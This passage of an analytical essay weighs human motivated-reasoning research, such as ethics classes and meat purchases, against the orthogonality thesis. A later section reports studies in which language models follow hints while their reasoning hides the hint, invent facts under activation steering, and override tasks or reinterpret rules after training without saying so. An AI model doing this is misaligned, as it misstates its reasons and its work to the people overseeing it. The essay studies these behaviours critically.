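The experiment had several weaknesses. The researchers couldn't fully control which discussion sections students enrolled in, so the groups weren't properly random. They obtained the receipts too late to register a plan for analyzing them. Their planned measure, a $10 restaurant voucher, showed no effect, with 10% of each group using it for a vegetarian meal. However, students redeemed only a third of the vouchers, and the margin of error was about six points either way. The teaching assistants also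 chose their own topics, and all who taught the meat sections were vegetarians.

In a follow-up, Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer (2023), in *Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics*, addressed some of these problems. They registered their main tests in advance, and most of the teaching assistants weren't vegetarians. All 730 students read Rachels's article, but only about half of them saw the film. The researchers had receipts for 113 of these students and compared them with 226 students who weren't taking the classes. The table shows the share of all purchases, including snacks and drinks, that contained meat in the two studies:

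| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 2020, studied meat | 28.1% | 24.8% |
| 2020, studied charity | 27.9% | 28.7% |
| 2023, studied meat with film | 29.6% | 20.9% |
| 2023, studied meat without film | 29.8% | 25.1% |
| 2023, not in the classes | 30.7% | 30.4% |

The students who didn't see the film are the most informative because they had only the article and a discussion that the teaching assistants tried to keep unemotional. Their meat purchases fell by 4.7 points, but this result is based on 57 people and was barely statistically significant (P = 0.047). The comparison students hadn't chosen to take philosophy, so they may have been less open to such arguments, though they had bought meat about as often beforehand.

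It is less clear how long the change lasts. In 2020, the economist Andrew Jalil and his colleagues reported a similar experiment with 215 students in economics classes, some of whom had a lesson of about 55 minutes on how meat affects the climate and their health. Meat fell from about 58% to 54% of those students' purchases. According to Schwitzgebel and colleagues, the share was back to roughly its old level by the end of the academic year. But in a longer follow-up published in 2023, Jalil and his colleagues reported that the lesson had reduced meat purchases for three years.

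It is also unclear whether the argument itself changed the students' behavior. After the first study, Schwitzgebel told Scientific American that he suspected social influence had mattered most and rational argument least, since classmates or teaching assistants might have made vegetarianism seem normal. His co-authors thought reason might have played a bigger role. The follow-up study gives their view some support, because students of nonvegetarian teaching assistants reduced their meat purchases about as much as students of vegetarian ones.

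But classmates may still have influenced each other. At the end of each session, students could anonymously pledge to avoid factory-farmed meat for 24 hours. The share who pledged ranged from 5% in one section to 79% in another, though everyone had read the same article. One teaching assistant reported that a student stood up and announced they would pledge, which seemed to encourage others.

Relying on what students said instead of their receipts would have been misleading. In the follow-up, the share who agreed that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical rose from 37% to 54%. But among students who said they would avoid such meat for the next month, or eat it at most once a week, 17% of purchases still contained meat, compared with 26% among the rest. In the first study, students' opinions on the ethics of meat were only weakly related to what they bought (a correlation of −0.13).

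Philosophical arguments don't always persuade people. In the 2020 study, the charity group read an article in which Singer argues that it is wrong to spend money on luxuries instead of giving it to save lives. Afterward, they were slightly less likely than the meat group to say they planned to avoid spending heavily on luxuries. The article may have annoyed them or made them realize how much they would have to give up.

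### Ethicists and philosophers

Schwitzgebel and Joshua Rust compared ethics professors with other professors and found that the ethicists behaved no better, which is surprising if fifty minutes of discussion can change what students eat. According to a summary of this work by Schwitzgebel and colleagues, ethicists were no more likely to give to charity, donate blood, answer students' emails or stay in touch with their mothers, and no less likely to litter or steal library books.

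In Schwitzgebel and Rust's 2014 survey of several hundred American professors, about 60% of the ethicists said that regularly eating the meat of mammals was morally bad, compared with 19% of professors outside philosophy. But 37% of the ethicists said they had eaten such meat at their last evening meal, compared with 45% of the professors outside philosophy, a difference that could have been due to chance. Self-report probably makes the ethicists look more consistent than they are, because people who have just called something wrong may be reluctant to admit doing it. Schwitzgebel and Rust avoided this problem on some other measures, for example by sending professors emails that appeared to come from students and counting the replies.

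These professors chose to study ethics, however, which could hide its effect on their behavior. People who find it hard to behave well may be especially drawn to the subject, and studying it could have improved them to about average. Self-selection can also make ethics seem to change behavior when it doesn't. When Philipp Schönegger and Johannes Wagner surveyed 417 professors in German-speaking countries in 2019, ethicists again behaved no better on most matters, but they did report eating less meat. The arguments may have persuaded them, or vegetarians may be more likely to become ethicists.

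In *Reasoning about Moral and Political Topics*, a chapter of *The Enigma of Reason*, Mercier and Sperber treat the findings on ethicists as support for Haidt's view that people use moral reasoning to excuse themselves. But if ethicists used their extra skill mainly to make excuses, we might expect them to behave worse than other professors. Schwitzgebel and colleagues offer two ways to reconcile the findings on ethicists with those on students. Ethicists may copy the conduct of colleagues in other fields, whatever their own opinions, while a class can change what students think their peers do. Or ethicists may already have made, as students, whatever changes philosophy was going to inspire.

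Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman tested philosophers' judgments rather than their conduct. In one moral dilemma, you can save five people from a runaway trolley by turning it onto a track where it will kill one person. In another, you can save them by pushing a man in front of it. Most people think pushing the man is worse, but those who consider that case first tend to judge turning the trolley more harshly than they otherwise would. In 2012, they reported that the order of such cases affected the judgments of several hundred professional philosophers about as much as those of other people. The order also affected which general principles the philosophers endorsed afterward. The philosophers were apparently choosing principles to fit judgments they had just made, much as Haidt's model predicts.

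In a second study, published in 2015, Schwitzgebel and Cushman made some participants pause and encouraged them to consider other versions of the case. This didn't reduce the effect. The effect was also no smaller among philosophers who said they were experts on the issue or that they already had a stable opinion about it.

The researchers chose the order at random, so self-selection can't explain the order effect. It could affect the comparison with other people, since the philosophers had chosen their profession and whether to take part. The philosophers also reported their own expertise and the stability of their opinions, and some probably exaggerated. But none of them had anything to gain from one order over the other, so the result is evidence that their judgments were unstable, not that they were defending their interests.

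### Reasoning with other people

According to Mercier and Sperber's argumentative theory, people should reason better when others can challenge them. Psychologists have often tested this with a puzzle about four cards, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other. The visible sides are E, K, 4 and 7, and people must decide which cards to turn over to check the rule that every card with a vowel has an even number on the back. The answer is E and 7, because only a vowel paired with an odd number would break the rule, but many people choose E and 4.

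In a 1998 experiment by David Moshman and Molly Geil, 9% of students working alone found the answer, compared with 75% of groups of five or six. One explanation would be that whoever already knew the answer persuaded the rest. But if 9% of people can solve the puzzle alone, the chance that a group of five contains at least one of them is

1 − 0.91⁵ ≈ 38%,

and for a group of six it is about 43%. Even if every such person convinced the whole group, fewer than half the groups would have been right. The estimate is rough, because only 32 students worked alone, but it suggests that some groups found an answer that no member had started with.

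In 2014, Emmanuel Trouche, Emmanuel Sander and Mercier tested another possibility, that people give in to whoever sounds most confident. They gave individuals written arguments with nothing to indicate how confident the writer was. Many people switched to the correct answer when they read a good argument for it, while hardly anyone switched to a wrong one.

In a 2016 study, Trouche and Mercier worked with Petter Johansson and Lars Hall, who had developed the choice-blindness experiments. Participants solved short logic problems and gave a reason for each answer. They then saw what they took to be other people's answers and reasons, and could change their own answers. For one problem, the researchers presented each participant's own answer and reason as someone else's, and told the participant they had originally chosen a different answer.

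Roughly half the participants noticed the trick. Of those who didn't, 56% in one experiment and 58% in another rejected their own argument. They were more likely to reject it if the answer was wrong, so they weren't just being hostile to strangers. The people who missed the trick may have been less attentive or less sure of their answers, so the percentages may not apply to everyone. Still, many people could evidently see what was wrong with an argument that had satisfied them a few minutes earlier. Like the students in Stanovich's experiments, they didn't use this ability on their own opinions without a prompt.

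It's harder to tell whether discussion improves moral judgments, because there is usually no agreed answer. Mercier and Sperber address this by citing a study by Patrick Leman and Gerard Duveen. In the study's story, one boy accidentally breaks six cups that he couldn't have known were behind a door, and another breaks one cup while trying to get at some sweets. Most nine-year-olds thought the first boy was naughtier. When children who disagreed discussed it in pairs, they were five times more likely to settle on the second boy, as adults would.

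Adults discussing real dilemmas are less likely to agree. According to *Moral Inferences*, a collection of research on moral reasoning, Mercier and three colleagues found that a strong argument can change someone's mind on a moral issue, but groups discussing a moral dilemma don't consistently converge. People may start from different values or lack a shared way of telling which argument is best. In a replication described in FORRT's *For everyday arguments prior beliefs play a larger role*, people preferred arguments that fit their beliefs, though they still rated good arguments above bad ones.

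### Singer's escalator and Stanovich's robots

In *The Expanding Circle* (1981), Peter Singer explains how reasoning might take people beyond what evolution prepared them for. He accepts that people evolved to help their relatives and those who might return the favor, and that the ability to reason evolved because it helped people survive and reproduce. But he compares starting to reason to stepping onto an escalator, because nobody can know in advance where it will lead. For example, someone who learns to count in order to keep track of goats can go on to prove theorems about prime numbers that will never help anyone survive or reproduce.

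Singer thinks ethics developed in a similar way. People who live in groups have to justify their conduct to one another, and "because it is good for me" convinces nobody else, so they give reasons that would apply to anyone in the same position. A person who does this has to admit that his own interests matter no more than anyone else's from the group's point of view. He may then wonder why only the group should count, since a foreigner's pain is as bad as a neighbor's. Singer argues that consistent reasoning eventually leads to equal concern for all beings that can suffer, including animals.

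People can refuse to follow a principle to its conclusion. Thomas Jefferson wrote that all men are created equal while he owned nearly two hundred slaves. In Mercier and Sperber's account, he used his great intelligence to find reasons against freeing them, including supposed defects in black people. Yet opponents of slavery later quoted his words, and the principle helped persuade other people of the conclusion he had resisted.

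Another difficulty is that reasoning needs starting points. *Are moral norms rooted in instincts?* quotes the philosopher Sharon Street, who argues that natural selection explains why people accept basic judgments, such as that they owe more to their own children than to strangers. If people's starting points all came from selection, making them more consistent would only rearrange the judgments selection gave them. Singer has answered that selection would hardly have favored equal concern for strangers, so that principle more likely comes from reason. But people can gain a reputation for fairness by endorsing an impartial principle, and this requires little sacrifice unless they also live by it.

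In *The Robot's Rebellion* (2004), Stanovich reaches a similar conclusion from Dawkins's description of living things as robots that carry and help copy genes. Fixed responses can be enough for an insect, but animals in a changing environment do better with general goals and the intelligence to work out how to achieve them. They may then achieve those goals in ways that don't spread their genes, as people do when they use contraception. Stanovich wants people to use reasoning to pursue their own interests when these conflict with spreading their genes.

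Contraception shows that people can act against the interests of their genes, but not that they can overcome an evolved drive. Selection gave people a desire for sex, and contraception lets them satisfy it. Stanovich's more relevant argument is that people can also evaluate their desires. A smoker may want a cigarette but wish she didn't, and acting on that wish may eventually end the craving. A follower of Hume would ask where the wish came from. If it came from a fear of dying young, one evolved drive has overcome a habit that exploited another. Stanovich adds that people should examine the goals they get from their culture just as critically, since ideas can spread without benefiting those who hold them.

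### Whether an older motive explains the change

A student may buy less meat after a philosophy class because of a motive she already had, without any change in her final goals. She may always have cared about animals and only now have learned how farms treat them, or she may want her classmates to think well of her.

The meat studies can't separate these possibilities. The charity group shows that studying just any moral question wasn't enough to change what students bought, and the results for students who didn't see the film suggest that the footage wasn't essential. But no group learned the facts about factory farms without the argument, or read the argument without discussing it with classmates. The comparisons of ethicists with other professors help even less, because they don't show what the ethicists were like before they studied ethics.

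Paxton, Ungar and Greene had a better design for this purpose. Their participants all heard the same conclusion, and only the quality of the argument and the time to consider it varied. A wish for approval would have affected both groups equally, so a reliable difference between them would have shown that people were responding to the argument itself. The replications found little or no difference. Trouche, Sander and Mercier found that people respond to good arguments when nobody is pressing them to agree, but their participants were solving logic problems and presumably wanted the right answer from the start.

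A more informative experiment would give students facts about farming that they already knew, vary only the quality of the argument, and track what they bought in private for a year or more. If the better argument had the larger effect, approval and new information would be poor explanations. Compassion for animals could still explain the result, since an argument can work by showing people that something they already care about is at stake. To rule that out, researchers would have to persuade people to value something they had no earlier sympathy for, and none of these studies attempted that.

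## Tests for motivated reasoning in language models

Psychologists can't ask someone the same question twice as if for the first time, so they usually have to compare groups of people. Nisbett and Wilson could show that position influenced shoppers in general, but not which shoppers would have chosen differently if the stockings had been in another order. With a language model, researchers can run the same question with and without one added sentence and see whether the answer changes. They can also read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning text it writes before it answers, and record or alter the numbers it computes as it works.

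### Answers that follow a hint

In *Catching rationalization in the act*, Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026) gave multiple-choice questions to three small models: Qwen-3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Gemma-3-4B. The questions came from the standard collections MMLU (knowledge of many subjects), ARC-Challenge (science), AQuA (algebra) and CommonsenseQA. Each model answered each question without a hint, then answered it again once for every option, with a hint pointing to that option. The researchers set the models to always pick the most likely next word so that chance wouldn't change the answers.

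Mirtaheri and Belkin count it as motivated reasoning when a model chooses A without a hint but B when a hint points to B. In these cases, the model often justified B without mentioning the hint, as if it would have chosen B anyway.

Some hints were statements that an expert had indicated the answer, and others were labels attached to the question that marked an option as correct. The most effective hints were answers inserted into the conversation as though the model had already given them, followed by a request for the model's reasoning. This resembles the choice-blindness experiments, where people explained why they had chosen a photograph they had actually rejected.

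The models resisted hints most often on algebra and followed them most often on common-sense questions, where a wrong answer is easier to justify. Lerman (2026), in *Confident but Conflicted*, found a similar limit when she gave four models conflicting evidence about 12 health claims. Some models were much easier to persuade than others, but none changed position much on claims that were clearly false.

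Mirtaheri and Belkin used probes to test whether a model was already going to follow the hint before it started reasoning. A language model turns each piece of text into a long list of numbers, called activations, and updates them in a series of layers. A probe is a separate, much simpler program trained to predict something from those numbers. The researchers trained probes on examples with known outcomes to predict whether the model would switch to the hinted answer, then tested them on new questions. For the expert hints and the labels, they left out responses whose reasoning mentioned the hint.

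The probes scored between 65% and 82% using only the activations from just before the model began to write its reasoning. This score is the chance that a probe rates a randomly chosen case of switching higher than a randomly chosen case without switching, so guessing would score 50%. The model's internal state therefore contained some information about whether it would rationalize before it wrote any reasoning.

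In one set of tests, with Qwen and expert hints, researchers used other probes to predict which option the hint had named. The predictions were right 99% of the time at the start of the reasoning, about 25% in the middle, as expected from guessing, and 95% near the end. The model seems to have returned to the hint as it approached its answer, though its reasoning never mentioned the hint.

These results don't show that the model had already decided. A model is presumably more likely to follow a hint when it is unsure of the answer, so a probe might be detecting only uncertainty. Mirtaheri and Belkin say they don't yet know which features their probes rely on, or whether those features cause the rationalization.

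It can also be reasonable to follow a hint. Suppose a model gives A a 50% chance of being right, B 30%, and C and D 10% each. An expert who is right 70% of the time, and otherwise equally likely to name any of the three wrong options, says B. By Bayes' rule, the chance that B is right is now

(0.3 × 0.7) / (0.3 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.1) = 75%.

The model should switch to B, and we can explain the switch without attributing a wish to the model, just as prior beliefs can explain some apparent bias in people. But the model should cite the expert as its reason for switching, and a chain of thought that gives other reasons misstates the cause.

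Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reports a case that looks more like rationalization. Its researchers gave Claude a hard math problem and a wrong hint about the answer. When they examined the model's internal activity, they found that Claude had made up an argument to agree with the user instead of following logical steps.

### Changing a decision from inside

Probes can show that a decision is predictable, but researchers have to intervene to show what causes it. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, studied how two models decide whether to use a tool, such as a program that looks up the weather. Probes could predict this decision before any reasoning, with scores above 90% for both models on both sets of problems.

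The researchers then averaged the activations from cases where a model used a tool and subtracted the average from cases where it didn't. This gave them a direction, **v**, that distinguished the two decisions. As the model worked on a new problem, they changed its activations **h** to

**h′** = **h** + α**v**,

where a positive α pushes the model toward using a tool and a negative α pushes it away.

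The strongest pushes reversed between 11% and 79% of decisions, depending on the model, the problems and the direction of the push. Pushing along a direction taken from an unrelated true-or-false task reversed no decisions, so the effect didn't come just from disturbing the model.

In one example, a user asked to hear the song "Baby Shark," but the model's only tool changed the volume. Normally the model explained that it couldn't play music. When the researchers pushed it toward using a tool, it noticed the same problem but then reasoned that the correct action was to set the volume to 100.

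Two other language models compared the reasoning before and after each push. For one model and one set of problems, they agreed on how to classify 58 cases in which a push had made the model use a tool. In 53 of these, the model had invented a fact, a setting or something the user supposedly wanted. When the researchers pushed models away from using a tool, the models invented much less and more often hesitated or wavered.

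This resembles the case of Gazzaniga's patient P.S., whose speaking hemisphere explained a choice it hadn't made. In both experiments, the experimenter knows that the explanation omits the real cause. But the researchers kept intervening on the model while it wrote its reasoning, so the experiment doesn't show that the model's state beforehand determined its choice. It also doesn't measure how often the model rationalizes without intervention.

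Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, looked at when reasoning makes a difference. They tested five small models on yes-or-no questions of four kinds, with and without a chain of thought, and trained probes to predict each final answer before the reasoning began. These are the results for Gemma 2 9B, the largest of the five:

| | Correct without reasoning | Correct with reasoning | Probe's score before reasoning |
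|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting anachronisms | 87.4% | 87.8% | 99.9% |
| Judging social behavior | 89.8% | 88.6% | 99.6% |
| Judging claims about sports | 77.8% | 89.0% | 95.6% |
| Logical deduction | 65.4% | 89.6% | 87.8% |

Reasoning helped most with logical deduction, where the answer was hardest to predict beforehand. On those problems, the model apparently worked out some of its answers as it wrote. Reasoning barely helped on anachronisms and social behavior, where the answer was almost perfectly predictable beforehand. The model may have already known those answers and then explained them, as a teacher would, which isn't motivated reasoning.

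When Cox and colleagues pushed the models toward wrong answers, the models sometimes made up facts to support them, for example that the soccer player Lionel Messi plays basketball. In other cases, they stated true facts and drew a conclusion that didn't follow. The same method had little effect on a model trained to reason before answering.

Written reasoning could also change answers that the models could reach without it. When Cox and colleagues replaced the chain of thought with an ellipsis, the models usually gave the same answer. But when the researchers substituted reasoning that contained a mistake, every model changed more than half of its answers about anachronisms.

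### Political personas

In 2025, Saloni Dash and colleagues told models to answer as people with particular traits, such as a political affiliation or gender. The models then showed biases resembling human motivated reasoning. *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (2026) suggests how an identity could have this effect. In its account, a norm tied to a social group redirects step-by-step reasoning toward building a justification. In its example, someone reading Kahan's gun-control table starts from the fact that his political identity is tied to gun control and ends up misreading the numbers to suit that identity.

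However, a model told to be a partisan may just be following instructions. Its training text contains a lot of writing by and about partisans, so it can imitate their bias without having any stake in the conclusion.

Pate, He and colleagues (2026), in *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs*, tested ten models without assigning them personas, using materials from four experiments on political opinion that had involved 8,558 people. In one experiment, some participants learned where the parties stood on an energy law and expected to have to justify their party affiliation, which made them agree with their party more. Across the four experiments, no model's pattern of responses correlated strongly with the human pattern.

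This suggests that the personas caused the earlier resemblance. But asking a model to justify its party affiliation may have no effect because it has no party, so the result doesn't show what it would do with a preference of its own. Several models also refused to answer so often that the researchers had to drop them from some comparisons.

### GPT-4o's essays about Putin

In *Kernels of Selfhood* (2025), Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a version of the essay-writing experiments on cognitive dissonance. In each of 150 separate conversations, GPT-4o wrote an essay favorable to Vladimir Putin, critical of him or about statistics. The researchers then asked it to rate Putin, telling it to ignore the essay and rely on its broad knowledge. It rated him much higher after a favorable essay and much lower after a critical one.

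A second study, with 900 conversations, varied whether GPT-4o was offered a choice. Some prompts ordered it to write a particular essay, while others said it could choose freely but one kind would be more useful. The gap in ratings between favorable and critical essays was 3.2 standard deviations without the offer of a choice and 4.2 with it. Both gaps are far larger than the effects found in people, probably in part because one model's answers vary less than those of many people.

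Lehr and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o has something that functions like a human sense of self, though they think it is most likely "a kind of emergent mimicry" and not a sign of consciousness. Cummins, Elson and Hussey (2025), in *Cognitive dissonance in large language models is neither cognitive nor dissonant*, offer a simpler explanation. A language model's answer depends on all the preceding text, so praise for Putin makes further praise more likely. When they supplied the essay themselves, the ratings still shifted toward its view, even though GPT-4o hadn't written it and so could hardly have been justifying its own conduct.

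Their experiments didn't vary choice, so they don't explain why offering a choice made the shift larger. Cummins and colleagues point out that small changes in a prompt often alter a model's output unexpectedly. In *Reply to Cummins et al* (2025), Lehr and colleagues answer that they had claimed only mimicry, and that new data invalidate the critics' evidence.

The effect of choice may support the view that GPT-4o was copying. Its training text probably included many reports that people change their attitudes more when they feel free to refuse, the result that Vaidis and Sleegers failed to reproduce. GPT-4o behaved the way textbooks describe people behaving, as we would expect if it had learned the pattern from such descriptions.

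*Stabilising Generative Models of Attitude Change* (2026) also raises doubts about whether dissonance arises in language models on its own. The researchers used language models to simulate participants in attitude-change experiments and built a psychological theory of such change into some of the simulated participants. A minimal version without a built-in theory showed no attitude change in any condition.

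### Whether more reasoning reduces the bias

In most of the human studies, people with greater reasoning ability were about as biased as everyone else. Two later studies found a similar pattern when they compared language models that reasoned more with ones that reasoned less. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026) compared reasoning models from four families with similar models that didn't reason before answering. The reasoning models were slightly more biased on average, but the difference was not statistically significant (P = 0.157).

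That test used only 30 items and concerned cognitive biases such as anchoring, in which a number seen earlier influences a later estimate. Such biases don't require a wish for any particular answer. Apart from anchoring, the models tended to err in the opposite direction from people.

*Confirming Our Biases?* (2026) tested newer models with slanted prompts. All of them tended to follow the slant, Claude Sonnet 4.5 the least and Gemini 3 Pro Preview the most, and setting them to reason more did not reduce the effect. But the effect was strong only when the prompt explicitly asked the model to support or challenge a view, and a model that does so on request is following instructions. More reasoning would help only if the model used it to question the request.

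### Trained tendencies as drives

A hint or persona is a poor substitute for an evolved drive, because deleting a line from the prompt removes it. Training is a closer parallel because it changes the model itself. The resulting tendencies persist from one conversation to the next, and the model doesn't acquire them by reasoning about whether they are worth having.

In *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, Howe and Carroll (2025) found that models trained toward a behavior by reinforcement learning, which rewards some responses over others, came to reinterpret written principles that conflicted with that behavior. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) describes a related effect, in which training meant to make models helpful and safe can lead a model to override the task it was given, sometimes without mentioning this in its reasoning.

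So a trained tendency can direct a model's reasoning, much as Hume thought passions direct ours. This is better evidence than the persona studies, because nobody told the models to imitate a biased person. But the models may still have learned from human writing how people explain away a rule, so their rationalizations aren't independent evidence of how any reasoning mind would behave.

A tendency also doesn't have to be a final goal. A model that has learned to recommend cautious investments may only have a habit of picking the cautious option from a list. If it valued caution for its own sake, we would expect it to look for other ways to reduce risk when no such option was available. These experiments show that training can bias a model's reasoning, but without evidence of that kind, they can't show whether reasoning could change a model's final goals.

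## Whether the human evidence supports the orthogonality thesis

Most of the experiments on people and language models measured what reasoning does to beliefs, while Bostrom's thesis is about final goals. Someone who wanted to use human psychology to support the thesis would have to connect the two, perhaps like this:

1. People have general intelligence, which includes the ability to think about their own goals.
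2. People often use their reasoning to serve their evolved drives without questioning them.
3. So general intelligence doesn't bring goal revision with it.
4. So an agent far more intelligent than any person could keep any final goal.

Premise 1 is hard to deny if general intelligence means whatever people have. *Architectural Wisdom* (2026) defines intelligence more narrowly, as accepting a goal and working within it, and defines wisdom as questioning whether the goal is worth pursuing. People who never question their goals would then lack wisdom, and the orthogonality thesis would be almost true by definition. But we would still want to know whether a very intelligent machine would also be wise, which we can't settle by definition.

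The experiments support premise 2 as long as it is limited to "often." People leaned toward conclusions that would earn them money, help them win a debate or let them feel they were being fair. Researchers seldom tested whether an evolved drive, such as the drive for status, caused this. Reasoning also sometimes seems to do more than serve existing wants, as when students bought less meat after a class on the ethics of eating it.

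Step 3 could mean that intelligence doesn't guarantee that people will revise their goals, or that it doesn't even make them more likely to. One intelligent person who thinks carefully about a bad goal and keeps it is enough to prove the first claim. To test the second, researchers would have to check whether more intelligent people revise their final goals more often. The studies of numeracy and intelligence compared people only on how biased their beliefs were.

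Step 4 is the weakest. People's drives are ones that natural selection favored, so the fact that people keep them doesn't show that a mind could go on wanting paperclips. People may also keep their goals because they don't think about them for long. Suppose a woman has a 1% chance of giving up a goal each time she thinks hard about it, and she does so ten times in her life. The chance that she ever gives it up is

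1 − 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 10%.

A machine with the same 1% chance that thought about the goal 500 times would give it up with a probability of

1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 99%.

So a faster thinker might be almost certain to drop a goal that most people keep for life. The calculation assumes that the chance of dropping the goal on each occasion doesn't depend on earlier ones, but someone who has rejected an argument ninety times may be unlikely to accept it the next time. Häggström would say that the chance is close to zero for an agent that judges every change by its present goal. He may be right, but his argument rests on an analysis of how such an agent would choose, and human psychology adds no support to it.

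In *General purpose intelligence*, Stuart Armstrong appeals to human nature in a different way. He points out that anyone who thinks some goal is incompatible with high intelligence must also think that a rich human society couldn't achieve that goal, however motivated it was, which seems absurd. If a powerful alien offered to cure every disease in return for a mountain of paperclips, people would plan the work brilliantly, but only because they wanted the cures. The example shows that intelligence can serve any goal, which is most of what Bostrom means, but it doesn't show that a thinker who had examined a goal could still want it for its own sake.

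### Possible revision, reliable revision and fixed goals

Much of the dispute becomes clearer if we separate three claims:

- **Revision is possible.** Some intelligent agents reflect on a final goal and change it.
- **Revision is reliable.** Any agent that is intelligent enough will reflect on a bad final goal and change it.
- **Fixed goals are possible.** However intelligent agents become, some of them could keep the final goal they have, even a bad one.

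If intelligence reliably leads agents to revise bad goals, a very intelligent agent can't keep one. But if revision is possible and not reliable, some agents could change their bad goals while others keep theirs, just as some smokers quit and others never do.

A hundred very intelligent people might grow up valuing their family's honor above everything, including other people's lives. After years of thought, thirty might reject this goal and seventy keep it. If the changes are real, they show that revision is possible, but the seventy who kept the goal show that it isn't reliable at their level of intelligence.

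The real human record seems mixed in the same way, and it counts only against the claim that intelligent agents reliably revise bad goals. It doesn't refute that claim, because revision might become reliable at a level of intelligence that no person has reached. For the same reason, the record can't prove that goals can stay fixed at every level of intelligence. It would cast doubt on the possibility of fixed goals only if nearly every able person who reflected on a bad goal gave it up.

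Müller and Cannon observe that humans sometimes revise their goals, which supports the possibility that a superintelligence could too. But the warning that a superintelligence might be dangerous only requires that it might not revise its goals, which is consistent with their observation. Their stronger claim is that the orthogonality thesis needs new arguments once intelligence includes reflection. We can't get those arguments from evidence about humans when the minds in question are far beyond ours.

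They also take the thesis to mean that intelligence is unrelated to the ability to reflect on goals. Dung considers this a misreading. Under Bostrom's thesis, a superintelligence could be better than anyone at writing ethics papers and at working out what it ought to do, and still not care about the answer.

Some of Müller and Cannon's own examples describe changes in means rather than goals. They compare a foot soldier, who looks for good ways to carry out an order, with a general, who may decide to lose a battle in order to win the war. The general thinks more broadly, but she still wants to win the war. Similarly, an adult who lets a child win at chess may have wanted an enjoyable afternoon from the start.

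Häggström claims that a superintelligence would rarely or never change its final goal outside special situations, which is more than the thesis requires. If people really do change their goals, that is some evidence against his claim, so it matters to him that these apparent changes might only be confusion. His closest human parallel to the paperclip maximizer is a heroin addict who robs his mother to pay for the next dose. But many addicts wish they could stop, unlike a paperclip maximizer. The example shows that a craving can persist against a person's better judgment, but not that anyone would choose to keep it.

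### Humans as a small sample of minds

Human minds are very similar to one another compared with the range of possible minds. Bostrom illustrates this with the philosopher Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill. Their personalities seem vastly different, but if their brains lay side by side, even an expert might not be able to tell which was whose. People inherited both their drives and their reasoning from the same ancestors, so a billion parents who love their children aren't a billion independent pieces of evidence about what intelligent minds care about.

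This is a serious objection to step 4, but it applies equally to hopeful arguments. If wise people tend to become kinder, the reason may be something about humans that a machine wouldn't share. In *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) suggest that a paperclip maximizer seems absurd to people because they have only dealt with human minds, so they think a goal is reasonable only if they can imagine a sane human having it.

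A small sample can still refute a universal claim. If even one person reflects fully on a cruel goal and keeps it, then intelligence at that level doesn't guarantee that a mind will revise such a goal.

Armstrong uses the variety among people as evidence for the thesis. He notes that brilliant scientists have included the left-wing Oppenheimer and the right-wing von Neumann, the humanitarian Darwin and the vindictive Newton. He also argues that if people can build a human-level AI at all, they could presumably give it any goal that a person has had, and people have included religious saints, serial killers and self-cannibals.

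Armstrong's examples are reasonable evidence that a wide range of goals is possible. They are much weaker evidence that intelligence and ethics are unrelated, because he chose the names. A list of smokers who lived to ninety and nonsmokers who died at forty wouldn't show that smoking is unrelated to lifespan. Armstrong says only that his examples "hint" at independence.

### Distorted beliefs and bad planning

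Research on motivated reasoning is largely about people whose desires make them reason worse, whereas the orthogonality thesis is about agents that could reason extremely well in pursuit of what they want. For example, a man who has convinced himself that his failing restaurant is about to recover will make bad predictions and plans for the restaurant. He is therefore a poor model of a superintelligence that sees the world accurately and still wants paperclips.

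Bostrom's own paper contains a partial reply. In the standard formal model, information never has negative value, because an agent that gains nothing from it can ignore it. But this result rests on the assumption that others can't see into the agent's mind. If they can, the agent may do better by knowing less, much as Trivers thought people do. Some self-deception could therefore be a good strategy for people whose faces reveal what they are thinking.

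A machine that could redesign itself would also have the option of rewriting its goals. Miller and colleagues imagine one that promises to reward a woman named Alice if she treats it well. Alice realizes that once she has done so, the machine will have no reason to reward her. Suppose, with invented numbers, that her help is worth 10 paperclips to the machine and the reward would use up 3. If she doesn't trust the machine, it gets nothing. If it visibly rewrites its final goals to include keeping promises, she helps and it gains 7 paperclips, so the change serves the goal it already had.

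Miller and colleagues think that a machine among many equally powerful rivals might trade away almost all of its original goal like this. They see such cases as counterexamples to a strong version of the thesis, in which any goal can be combined with any level of intelligence in every environment. The cases don't rule out a weaker version, in which each combination is possible in some environment, because a machine with no rivals wouldn't need anyone's trust and could keep its goal.

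People can't rewrite their goals at will, so distorting their beliefs may be the best substitute they have. If so, self-deception is a consequence of human limits and a poor guide to minds without them. This is a sound objection to treating the bias experiments as a model of superintelligence, but it doesn't apply to evidence from people who see their situation clearly and still don't change.

### The need for justification

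Many people in the moral wiggle room experiments needed an excuse to be selfish. That would be odd if reasoning only served people's drives, and it suggests that reasons have some influence on people. Müller and Cannon note that philosophers often hold people responsible for an act only if they could respond to reasons for and against it, including moral ones.

A paperclip maximizer might lie about why it was dismantling a hospital to avoid interference, but it would have no need to justify this to itself. People who rationalize usually have at least two motives, such as wanting money and wanting to be fair. Much of the evidence for premise 2 comes from such people, who differ in an important way from the imagined superintelligence because they don't have a single fixed goal.

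This supports Müller and Cannon less than it might seem to. A follower of Hume can count the wish to be justified as one more passion, and a mind without that passion would feel no pressure to justify itself. Also, a poor excuse often satisfied people in the experiments. If they could ease their consciences by declining to click a button, they had a motive to find reasons, but not necessarily good ones.

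Any mind that learned to reason by exchanging arguments with others might acquire the same wish. People may have learned this way, and language models learn from an enormous record of people justifying themselves. But the wish would then result from how those minds developed. To challenge the orthogonality thesis, someone would have to show that no mind could become highly intelligent in any other way.

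### Whether the argument undermines itself

If people mostly reason to defend what they want, people who argue about orthogonality presumably do too. A researcher who has spent her career warning about AI has a motive to accept the thesis, and an engineer who builds AI has a motive to reject it. Anyone who uses premise 2 to dismiss the other side should be equally suspicious of their own argument.

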